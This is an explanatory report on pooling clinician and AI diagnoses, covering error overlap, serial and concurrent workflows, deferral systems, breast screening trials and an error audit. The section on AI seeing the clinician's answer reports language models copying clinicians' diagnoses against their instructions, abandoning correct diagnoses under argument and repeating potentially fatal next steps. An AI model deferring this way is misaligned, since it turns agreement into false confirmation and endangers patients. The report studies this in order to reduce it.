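| Physicians, AI answering first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

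The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI answered first (1.1 to 16). With the AI first, they took slightly less time, 631 seconds per case instead of 688, but that difference was not significant.

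The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes anything they gained just by looking at the case again. In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, clinicians who revised without any outside help gained 2.5 points. Seeing the AI's answer also made some responses worse, as scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

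### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

The custom instructions told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that it wasn't. Everett and colleagues then took 58 cases, 29 from each arm, and counted how often the AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. In the cases where the AI answered first, they compared its list with the diagnoses of a physician from the other arm who had the same vignette.

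The AI repeated all three diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. This analysis was unplanned, and the diagnosis percentages represent only 14 cases and one case, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

When a clinician answers first and then shows that answer to the AI, only the clinician's judgement is independent. The AI's agreement looks like confirmation even when the AI has only repeated the clinician's answer. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the clinician was wrong and the AI right on 180. If the AI adopted the clinician's answer in 30% of those cases, shared errors would rise from 20 to 74.

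Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of language models from five developers. Each diagnosed 61 difficult published cases, first alone and then after reading a clinician's list of diagnoses. The models became 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis when the clinician's list contained it, partly by copying, and 5.4 points less likely when the list omitted it. That drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

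The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Across 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps at least once. Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with each model about the diagnosis. GPT-4o always switched from a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. Its agreement at the end of a discussion is therefore almost no evidence that the diagnosis is right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 had the opposite weakness, switching in response to only about 27% of correct arguments and 6% or 7% of wrong ones. Lopez and colleagues suggest having compliant models answer before the clinician says anything, and treating resistant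 ones as a separate second opinion that isn't worth debating.

Two simple measures reduced the damage. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident recovered most of the lost accuracy in the three models tested. The other measure was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Models then repeated 5.3% of potentially fatal steps, down from 32.1%, but this filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps.

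Better still, the software can send the AI only the case, store its answer, and reveal nothing until the clinician has answered too, so the order doesn't matter. The separation is incomplete if the notes include the clinician's suspicions, because an AI that reads "chest pain, probably reflux" has already seen the clinician's first answer.

### Serial and concurrent work

In serial work, the clinician diagnoses the case alone, then sees the AI's answer and can revise. In concurrent work, the AI's answer is available from the start. One comparison found that concurrent work preserved independent judgement better, even though serial work sounds better suited to it.

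*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) introduces PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature before answering, and tests it on 82 published cases of rare hormonal and metabolic diseases. PULSE alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.3% of cases, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists and 23.4% for residents. Five junior specialists then used PULSE serially, while three others and three residents used it concurrently.

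| | Top-1 accuracy | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, junior specialists | 47.6% to 56.1% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Concurrent, junior specialists | 45.1% to 59.8% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Concurrent, residents | 48.8% to 62.2% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Accuracy was similar, but the specialists who worked serially made nearly the same mistakes as PULSE. PULSE was wrong on 35 of the 82 cases, and after revising, each of these specialists was right on at most three of those. Physicians who worked concurrently were right on three to 14 of them, but they also missed more of the cases that PULSE got right.

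The difference may have arisen because the serial group had already finished thinking about the case and only had to decide whether to switch. But the groups consisted of different people, with only 11 physicians between them, so individual habits could account for much of the difference. The kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues was also serial, but its participants still performed far worse than the AI because they left so many good suggestions unused. They all saw the same fixed suggestions instead of chatting with the model, which the researchers think may have encouraged more deliberate use.

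Other evidence mildly favors concurrent work for accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with live suggestions had an adjusted top-3 accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 62.3% without.

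Both arrangements are forms of assisted diagnosis, but in serial work the clinician also gives a first answer before seeing the AI's. That first answer is useful for pooling only if the software keeps it after the clinician revises it, and a fixed rule combines it with the AI's answer.

### Warnings and confidence signals

If clinicians will see the AI's answer, a hospital can try to make them more selective about accepting it. In a randomised trial of June 2026, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, who ran the planted-error trial in Pakistan, tested whether accuracy reminders and colour-coded signals of the AI's confidence could do this.

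The value of any such signal depends on how it changes the clinician's use of good advice as well as bad. In the worked example of advice, the clinician adopted half of the AI's useful corrections and 40% of its harmful ones, and ended with 142 errors, 52 of them shared with the AI. If a general reminder halved both rates, shared errors would fall to 36, but the clinician's total would rise to 171 because the clinician would adopt fewer useful corrections. A signal that halved only the harmful rate would also reduce shared errors to 36, and would cut the total to 126.

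A general reminder doesn't help clinicians tell good advice from bad. A confidence signal can, but only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. As described earlier, the AI's confidence was very informative for distorted photographs and almost useless in the tests by Xu and colleagues. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar's research on radiologists found that advice worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. He proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing them the AI's view only when they are unsure.

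Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, already uses a system called AI Consult, which reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows green, yellow or red alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In the Kenyan randomised trial mentioned earlier, which covered 9,691 patients, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Reviewers judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate.

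This means that the system rarely raised an unreasonable alarm, but it doesn't show how often the system missed a visit that needed one. Those missed visits are the errors that the system and the clinician share. A system that works from the clinician's notes is likely to share some errors, since it can't react to a symptom that nobody wrote down.

### A second clinician for disagreements only

In the hybrid confirmation tree mentioned earlier, a second clinician decides only the cases on which the first clinician and the AI disagree. Berger and colleagues give the average number of clinicians each case requires as

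2 − [h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)],

where h is a clinician's accuracy, m is the AI's, and their errors are unrelated. The bracket is the chance that the first clinician and the AI agree.

If clinicians are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree uses an average of 1.26 clinicians per case. Out of 1,000 cases, the first clinician and the AI are both right on 720, are both wrong on 20, and disagree on 260. The second clinician settles 208 of the disagreements correctly, so the tree is right on 928 cases. Of the 72 errors, 52 are disagreements that the second clinician settles wrongly. In the other 20, the first clinician and the AI make the same mistake, so the second clinician never sees the case.

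The table shows the effect of overlapping errors. The second row assumes that the first clinician and the AI answer separately but their errors have a correlation of 0.3. In the third row, the first clinician sees the AI's answer first and follows it as often as in the worked example of advice. For simplicity, every row assumes that the second clinician is right on 80% of referred cases.

| First clinician and AI | Cases referred | Errors nobody checks | Errors on referred cases | Cases right |
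|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated errors | 260 | 20 | 52 | 928 |
| Separate, overlapping errors | 188 | 56 | 38 | 906 |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer first | 138 | 52 | 28 | 920 |

Referrals fall in the second and third rows partly because more errors pass as agreement, but a manager could mistake the drop for greater efficiency. Random checks would find few of these errors. Rereading a tenth of the 740 agreed cases in the first row would take 74 extra readings and include only about two of the 20 unchecked errors.

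In the six datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three people, and it was more accurate even than votes among 15 people. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six, because it was either much more accurate than the people or too closely correlated with them for their votes to help. A hospital that used the tree with such an AI would give up some accuracy so that at least one clinician approved every decision. It could instead use log-odds weights, which would let a sufficiently accurate AI outvote two clinicians.

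For yes-or-no questions, the hospital can adjust the tree by changing the score at which the AI flags a case. If the threshold is so low that the AI flags every case, a flag from either clinician is enough, and if it is so high that the AI flags none, both clinicians have to flag the case. A cancer screening programme might set the threshold low to catch more tumours, though this would also produce more false alarms.

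The calculation assumes that the second clinician doesn't know what the first two answered. A second clinician who sees both answers may defer to the AI or to a senior colleague, which brings back the dependence the tree was meant to avoid. Extra information about the patient doesn't create this problem. In one arrangement in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, senior readers reviewed mammograms the AI had flagged. They dismissed over half of these flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI could not take into account. Some screening programmes instead settle disagreements in a consensus meeting, where readers discuss the images.

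Nobody has yet tested the tree on open-ended diagnosis, though Berger and colleagues expect it to work there. A hospital would first have to define disagreement. If the clinician lists pneumonia and then embolism, and the AI lists them the other way round, a rule based on first choices would send the case to a second clinician even though the two largely agree. The second clinician might also name a third condition, leaving no majority.

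### Letting a program choose who decides

The tree uses a clinician's judgement in every case, whereas learned deferral uses a program to choose, case by case, between the AI's answer and a clinician's. The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2022). A journal version followed in 2023.

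CoDoC works with any diagnostic AI that gives a confidence score, without changing the AI or using the image. To train it, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinician's verdict and the true outcome for each of many past cases. From these, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score. Suppose a score of 0.55 counts as a flag. If the AI was right on only 60% of past cases that scored near 0.55, and clinicians were right on 75%, CoDoC defers to a clinician. At a score of 0.01, where the AI may almost never be wrong, CoDoC keeps the AI's answer. Another setting determines how much weight a missed disease gets relative to a false alarm.

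Diseases are rare in screening, so there are few examples of disease at any given score. Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on 12,169 British mammograms, which included only 243 cancers. If they had picked the score range that worked best on those cases, the choice could have depended on a handful of patients. So they smoothed the estimates by letting cases with similar scores contribute to each one, and used another 48,586 mammograms to choose how much to smooth.

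They then tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 other women, 414 of whom had cancer. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may arbitrate. When CoDoC could defer to this whole process, sensitivity was 68.3%, compared with 67.6% for the radiologists alone, and specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1%. The radiologists' workload fell by 66%, which implies that the AI alone would have read roughly two thirds of the mammograms.

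Another version deferred to a single radiologist and needed only 0.15 human readings per woman. Its specificity was slightly higher than that of double reading, at 96.5%, but its sensitivity was only 64.4%. Compared with double reading, it would have avoided about 100 false alarms in the test group and missed about 13 more cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading because they treated a drop in sensitivity of up to 5 percentage points as acceptable, which is generous for a test meant to find cancer.

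CoDoC also depends on the AI's confidence score being low or borderline when the AI is likely to be wrong. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it cut false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly with the other two. When the AI is confidently wrong, CoDoC accepts its answer and no clinician sees the case, so clinicians can neither copy the error nor correct it.

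Later systems follow the same idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* describes one that grades liver scarring and calls on a radiologist only when needed, which reduced radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. Other methods combine the AI's and the clinician's answers instead of choosing between them. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes LECODU, which can do either.

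The original approach did less well in a recent test. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the findings, radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. A program that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was also right on 92.0%, so it added nothing. When the program could also choose a radiologist who sees the AI's answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and it sent only 38% of the decisions to a radiologist.

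That is a large gain from a small dataset. The program did equally well when it was given only the condition in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, so it was learning which source is best for each condition, not which images are difficult. Sun and colleagues also had to merge the readings of up to ten radiologists into one, so their results don't show that the program can work with any individual doctor. They repeated the result on two larger datasets, but had to simulate both the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings.

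### Readings, time and ignored advice

Collecting separate judgements usually takes more resources than having the AI advise clinicians. The table compares the options for 1,000 cases, using the same clinicians and AI as before and assuming that their errors are unrelated when they answer separately.

| Workflow | Clinicians' readings | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 100 |
| One clinician | 1,000 | 200 |
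| One clinician who sees the AI's answer | 1,000 | 142 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 1,260 | 72 |
| Two clinicians, with a third for disagreements | 2,320 | 104 |

The tree takes 260 more readings than advice and makes 70 fewer errors, which is one error avoided for every three or four extra readings. That is worthwhile if the errors are serious and a second clinician is available, though a small hospital may not have one at night. When errors overlap, as in the second row of the earlier table, the tree makes 94 errors, barely fewer than the AI alone.

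In the breast screening study, about 90% of the extra readings took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. Written cases take much longer. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each vignette, so a second opinion on a quarter of cases would take a lot of time.

The tree also loses fewer of the AI's correct answers. Of the 180 cases that only the AI gets right, a clinician who sees its answer ignores it in 90, while the second clinician in the tree rejects it in 36. The second clinician has no earlier diagnosis to defend and, if the software hides the other answers, doesn't know which one came from the AI.

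The software could show the AI's answer once the clinician's own answer is final, so that clinicians can still learn from it, as the novices reading lung scans did. Ideally, it would also show the true diagnosis when that becomes known, so that clinicians don't learn the AI's mistakes too.

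## Breast screening as a large-scale test

Breast screening already pools separate judgements. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, which is known as double reading. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, which ends in a normal result or a recall for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian service in which a highly experienced third radiologist settles disagreements. Swedish and German programmes instead hold a consensus meeting whenever one or both readers flag a mammogram.

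*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) lists three roles for an AI in a screening programme. It can be an independent reader that replaces one of the radiologists, a triage tool whose score decides how many radiologists read a mammogram, or an aid whose marks the radiologist sees. Only an independent reader makes the programme a hybrid pool, because a triage tool has no vote and an aid turns the reading into assisted diagnosis. The largest studies mostly tested triage and aids.

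### MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI both to triage mammograms and to aid the radiologists reading them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or to screening with an AI program called Transpara. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

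Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, and did 44.2% fewer readings. They recalled 1,110 women, compared with 1,027 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. That difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening could have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. This ruled out an increase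 of 20% or more, as the researchers had designed the trial to do.

The ecancer headline *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) is too strong. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and the control group had 59, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. ecancer reports that screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. The two groups were almost the same size, yet the AI group had 65 more cancers. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, so many of the extra cancers found at screening would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding those early may help, but others might never have harmed anyone. If the AI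 group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on any fall in interval cancers.

MASAI tested several uses of AI together, so it can't show what an independent AI vote would add. Radiologists saw the AI's score before they began to read. At the end of each reading they turned on its marks, which were available for scores of 8 and above. They were also told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false. The trial could have found extra cancers because the AI and the radiologists made errors on different mammograms, because radiologists looked harder when the score was high, or because of the instruction to recall. The trial has no record of what the same radiologists would have decided without the score.

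The same goes for the cancers that screening missed. For most women in the AI group, one reader examined the mammogram, knowing that the AI had scored it below 10. If that reader missed a cancer, nobody can tell whether the tumour was hard for both the reader and the AI to see or whether the low score had reassured the reader.

### ScreenTrustCAD

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study in which two radiologists and an AI from the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

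| First readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. Of the 269 cancers, the AI alone flagged 19 and the second radiologist alone flagged eight, so replacing the second radiologist with the AI increased the number found by 11.

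This fits the earlier argument that a partner of a different kind can add more than another of the same kind, although 19 against eight is a small sample. The AI missed 23 cancers that a radiologist flagged, both radiologists missed 19 that the AI flagged, and the AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 227. Calculating an error correlation would also require the number of cancers that all three missed, which is unknown because women with three normal readings had no further tests.

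In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used the same design with Transpara and 15,356 women in Germany. Ten of the 115 cancers were flagged only by the AI, which missed 13 others. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a slow-growing type. The 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. The AI found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found seven. Lobular cancers also stood out among the AI's finds in the contralateral study. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have raised the number of cancers found from 105 to about 111, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI and the radiologists tended to miss different kinds of cancer, which a simple count of extra cancers would not show.

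### PRAIM

The largest study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites in the German screening programme (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The AI software, made by Vara, had two functions. It tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see these tags in their worklists. It also had a "safety net", which stayed hidden until a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious. If the software rated that mammogram highly suspicious, it then showed an alert, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

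In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, so the study was not randomised. Some used it mainly for mammograms it had tagged as normal and used their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore had easier cases. After the researchers adjusted for this, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the adjusted gap comes from the statistical model. Several checks supported that model, but MASAI's random assignment is a better safeguard against this bias. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

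The safety net is a form of serial advice. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about mammograms they had just judged normal and changed their minds on 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be slightly too strong. An alert counted as accepted when one radiologist changed their verdict, and the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same cancers anyway.

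The "normal" tags could have the opposite effect. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Normal mammograms are quicker to read, so some of this gap would exist without the AI. But if the AI wrongly tags a cancer as normal, the radiologist may spend less time on it and miss it too.

PRAIM's figures are ambiguous about whether the AI's "normal" tag led radiologists to miss cancers. Among mammograms that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group (20 cancers) and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group (25 cancers). However, radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these mammograms to a consensus meeting, so the tag doesn't seem to have made them less willing to flag one. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance or to which mammograms ended up in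 each group.

### What panels do with flags from the AI alone

In a hybrid pool of one radiologist and an AI, the AI's distinct contribution is the cancers that it flags and the radiologist does not. These all go to arbitration, where people decide whether to recall the woman. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI was the only reader to flag 1,898 mammograms. The consensus panels recalled 87 of those women, and 19 had cancer.

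AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis comparing flags from different readers in the same trial. The last column below can be derived from the other two.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
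| The AI | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet flags from the AI alone led to twice as many cancer diagnoses per flag. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, panels recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of those had cancer. The panels appear to have given too much weight to the radiologists' votes and too little to the AI's.

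Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew two radiologists had already found nothing suspicious. If so, ScreenTrustCAD would underestimate the AI, since in a real pool of one radiologist and an AI, only one radiologist would have judged the mammogram normal.

However, the panels may have dismissed few cancers, because the cancer rate among recalled women would also be high if the panels had picked out the few convincing flags and correctly rejected the rest. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the panel recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged (149 of 861), and ten of those recalled had cancer. The panel recalled almost four times as large a share as in Stockholm but found barely more cancers per 100 flags (1.2). This comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI programs and thresholds.

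Finding out how many dismissed flags were cancers requires following the women for years. The ScreenTrustCAD investigators planned to do this, as did Eisemann and colleagues for the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. Warren and colleagues already had the follow-up because they used old mammograms, mostly from 2016. Their study included 45,602 women from two London screening centres, with 39 months of records. One version of the workflow used the verdicts of the two original readers, and the other replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under their centres' usual rules.

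| Cancers | AI version, flagged | AI version, after arbitration | Two readers, flagged | Two readers, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening (352) | 349 | 325 | 352 | 326 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 44 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 80 | 19 | 30 | 13 |
| Total (723) | 473 | 356 | 403 | 347 |

Before arbitration, the version with the AI detected 70 more cancers than the version without it. Almost all of this difference came from cancers that nobody had found at the original screening. Arbitration reduced the difference to nine, which could be due to chance.

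In total, the arbitrators dismissed 2,400 of the AI's flags, and 93 of the women flagged (3.9%) had a cancer that was found at that screening or later. Thirteen of the cancers were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. *Does arbitration work?* (Williams, Deane and colleagues, 2021) followed 829 women at an English hospital trust whom arbitrators had cleared after two human readers disagreed. Eleven of them (1.3%) had a cancer in the same breast at the next screening. The corresponding figure for the dismissed AI flags is 2.2%, though it includes cancers in either breast.

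Arbitration was still useful, since it rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. But the AI had also flagged about 105 of the cancers that came to light later, and the arbitrators rejected 80 of those flags, or roughly 76%. For cancers that the original readers had not found, the arbitrators were no better than chance at telling the AI's correct flags from its false alarms. Overlapping errors would produce this result. The arbitrators had similar training to the first reader and looked at the same images, so a cancer too subtle for the first reader was often too subtle for them.

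Some of those rejections were reasonable. For 84 of the 93 dismissed cancers, experts had recorded where the tumour was or later appeared. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong places, and in another 20 it had marked the right place along with wrong ones. The arbitrators could also check the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and a spot that hasn't changed looks harmless. Even a recall might not have led to a diagnosis, since some tumours found three years later would have been tiny or absent at the time of screening.

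Simulated arbitration can miss this effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms. In its simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised cancer detection by 17.7%. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found that detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of less than 3%. The two studies used different women, but the difference in arbitration probably explains much of the gap.

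Warren and colleagues suggest showing arbitrators how confident the AI is in each mark, letting the AI use earlier mammograms, and telling readers afterwards which flags were cancers. A programme could also recall women directly when the AI is very confident. This would keep the panel from dismissing cancers that only the AI found, but the panel would also no longer screen out the AI's false alarms in those cases.

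### Cancers found between screenings

When every reader misses a cancer, the error goes undetected at the time because nobody does a biopsy after a normal result. The first sign is usually a lump or other symptom months later. Cancers diagnosed between screenings in this way are called interval cancers, and they are the best available evidence of shared misses. Researchers can use a cancer registry to count them for every woman screened, and a biopsy confirms each one without relying on anyone's reading of the original mammogram.

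Most interval cancers, however, are not misses. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists still saw nothing abnormal in 68.9% of cases, which left 31.1% as possible misses. That share may be too high, because radiologists can more easily see a faint shadow as a tumour when they know that one was later diagnosed.

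This limits what any reader can achieve. According to an estimate quoted by ecancer, 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted at the previous screening, which would be 19 to 28 of the 93 in MASAI's control group. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group, so if that difference is real, AI-supported screening prevented a large share of those that better reading could prevent. The limit also means that a trial of this size could easily miss a real benefit. If AI had prevented a quarter of interval cancers, which would mean catching nearly every visible one, the number would have fallen from 93 to about 70, and the difference would still not have been statistically significant.

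Sorting interval cancers by whether they were visible at screening gives a better measure, but leaves very few cases. Among 12 interval cancers in Waugh and colleagues' study, reviewers classed five as clear misses, four as showing minimal signs and three as invisible at screening. Transpara had given its top score to all five clear misses, two of the four with minimal signs and none of the invisible ones. In this small group, the AI shared none of the radiologists' clear misses. But about a tenth of all women get the top score, and for most of them a panel would still have had to judge whether they had cancer.

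Counts of interval cancers also leave out slow-growing tumours that everyone missed and that caused no symptoms before the next screening. In the London data, 235 cancers were found at the next screening, compared with 136 between screenings. The counts also depend on the length of the interval, which is three years in Britain and usually two in Sweden, so rates from different programmes are not directly comparable.

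Finally, some interval cancers had been flagged and then dismissed. In the London study, 124 of the 136 interval cancers would still have gone undetected at screening with the AI. Neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged 92 of these, which are the possible shared misses. The reader, the AI or both had flagged the other 32, but the arbitrators had cleared the women. A programme that counted only interval cancers would attribute all 124 to the readers and the AI, even though about a quarter were the arbitrators' mistakes or were nobody's mistake because the tumour was not yet visible.

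## Checking error overlap and overseeing the system in use

A screening programme can use interval cancers to estimate, after a delay, how often its readers and its AI missed the same tumour. Most other diagnoses have no equivalent record, so a hospital that wants to know whether a language model fails on the same patients as its doctors has to measure this itself, preferably before anyone relies on the model. In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed an audit to do this. They describe the framework as conceptual and know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

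### The paired-error audit

Clinicians first diagnose each case and write down a plan without seeing the AI's answer. The hospital then runs the model on the same information, using a version that stays fixed throughout the audit. Evaluators score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance and fill in the four-cell table.

This first round shows only which of the clinicians' errors the AI could correct, because nobody has yet reacted to its answers. Amoei and colleagues therefore want a second round in which clinicians use the model. The hospital then makes two decisions, using limits it set beforehand. The first is whether the model is accurate enough and shares few enough errors with clinicians. The second is whether the harm from the model's own errors is manageable and clinicians still judge independently. If the shared errors are concentrated in one type of case, the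 hospital can use the model only for other types.

Their example has 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), or about seven. Both are actually wrong on 15, which is 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, a limit of 1.2 times the number expected by chance, so this model would fail.

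### Why the ratio and the correlation disagree

A ratio of 2.1 looks much worse than the error correlation (phi) for the same table, which is only about 0.10. Both measures reflect the same excess of about eight shared errors over the seven expected by chance. The ratio divides the total number of shared errors by those seven, a small number because both parties are usually right. Phi divides the excess by about 77, which is close to what the excess would be if the two always erred together.

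The AI is right on 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, so it is still a useful check. But if their errors were unrelated, it would be right on about 88. The overlap roughly doubles the number of errors that neither can catch, from about 7 to 15.

A fixed limit on the ratio is also stricter for more accurate pairs. If a clinician and an AI are each wrong on 40% of cases, a ratio of 1.2 corresponds to a phi of 0.13. If each is wrong on 10%, phi is 0.02, and at 2% it is 0.004. A pair with unrelated errors, each wrong on 20% of cases, would share 40 errors per 1,000 cases and meet the limit, while the pair in the example shares only 15 and doesn't. The limit therefore makes sense only alongside a strict accuracy requirement.

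Few real pairs are likely to meet it. A mix of easy and hard cases is enough to push the ratio well above 1.2, even if nothing else links the two sets of errors. The three pairs of clinicians and AI compared earlier had ratios of 1.4 to 2.4. The lowest was for a single physician paired with the best of the older language models, and adding a physician had improved that model's accuracy.

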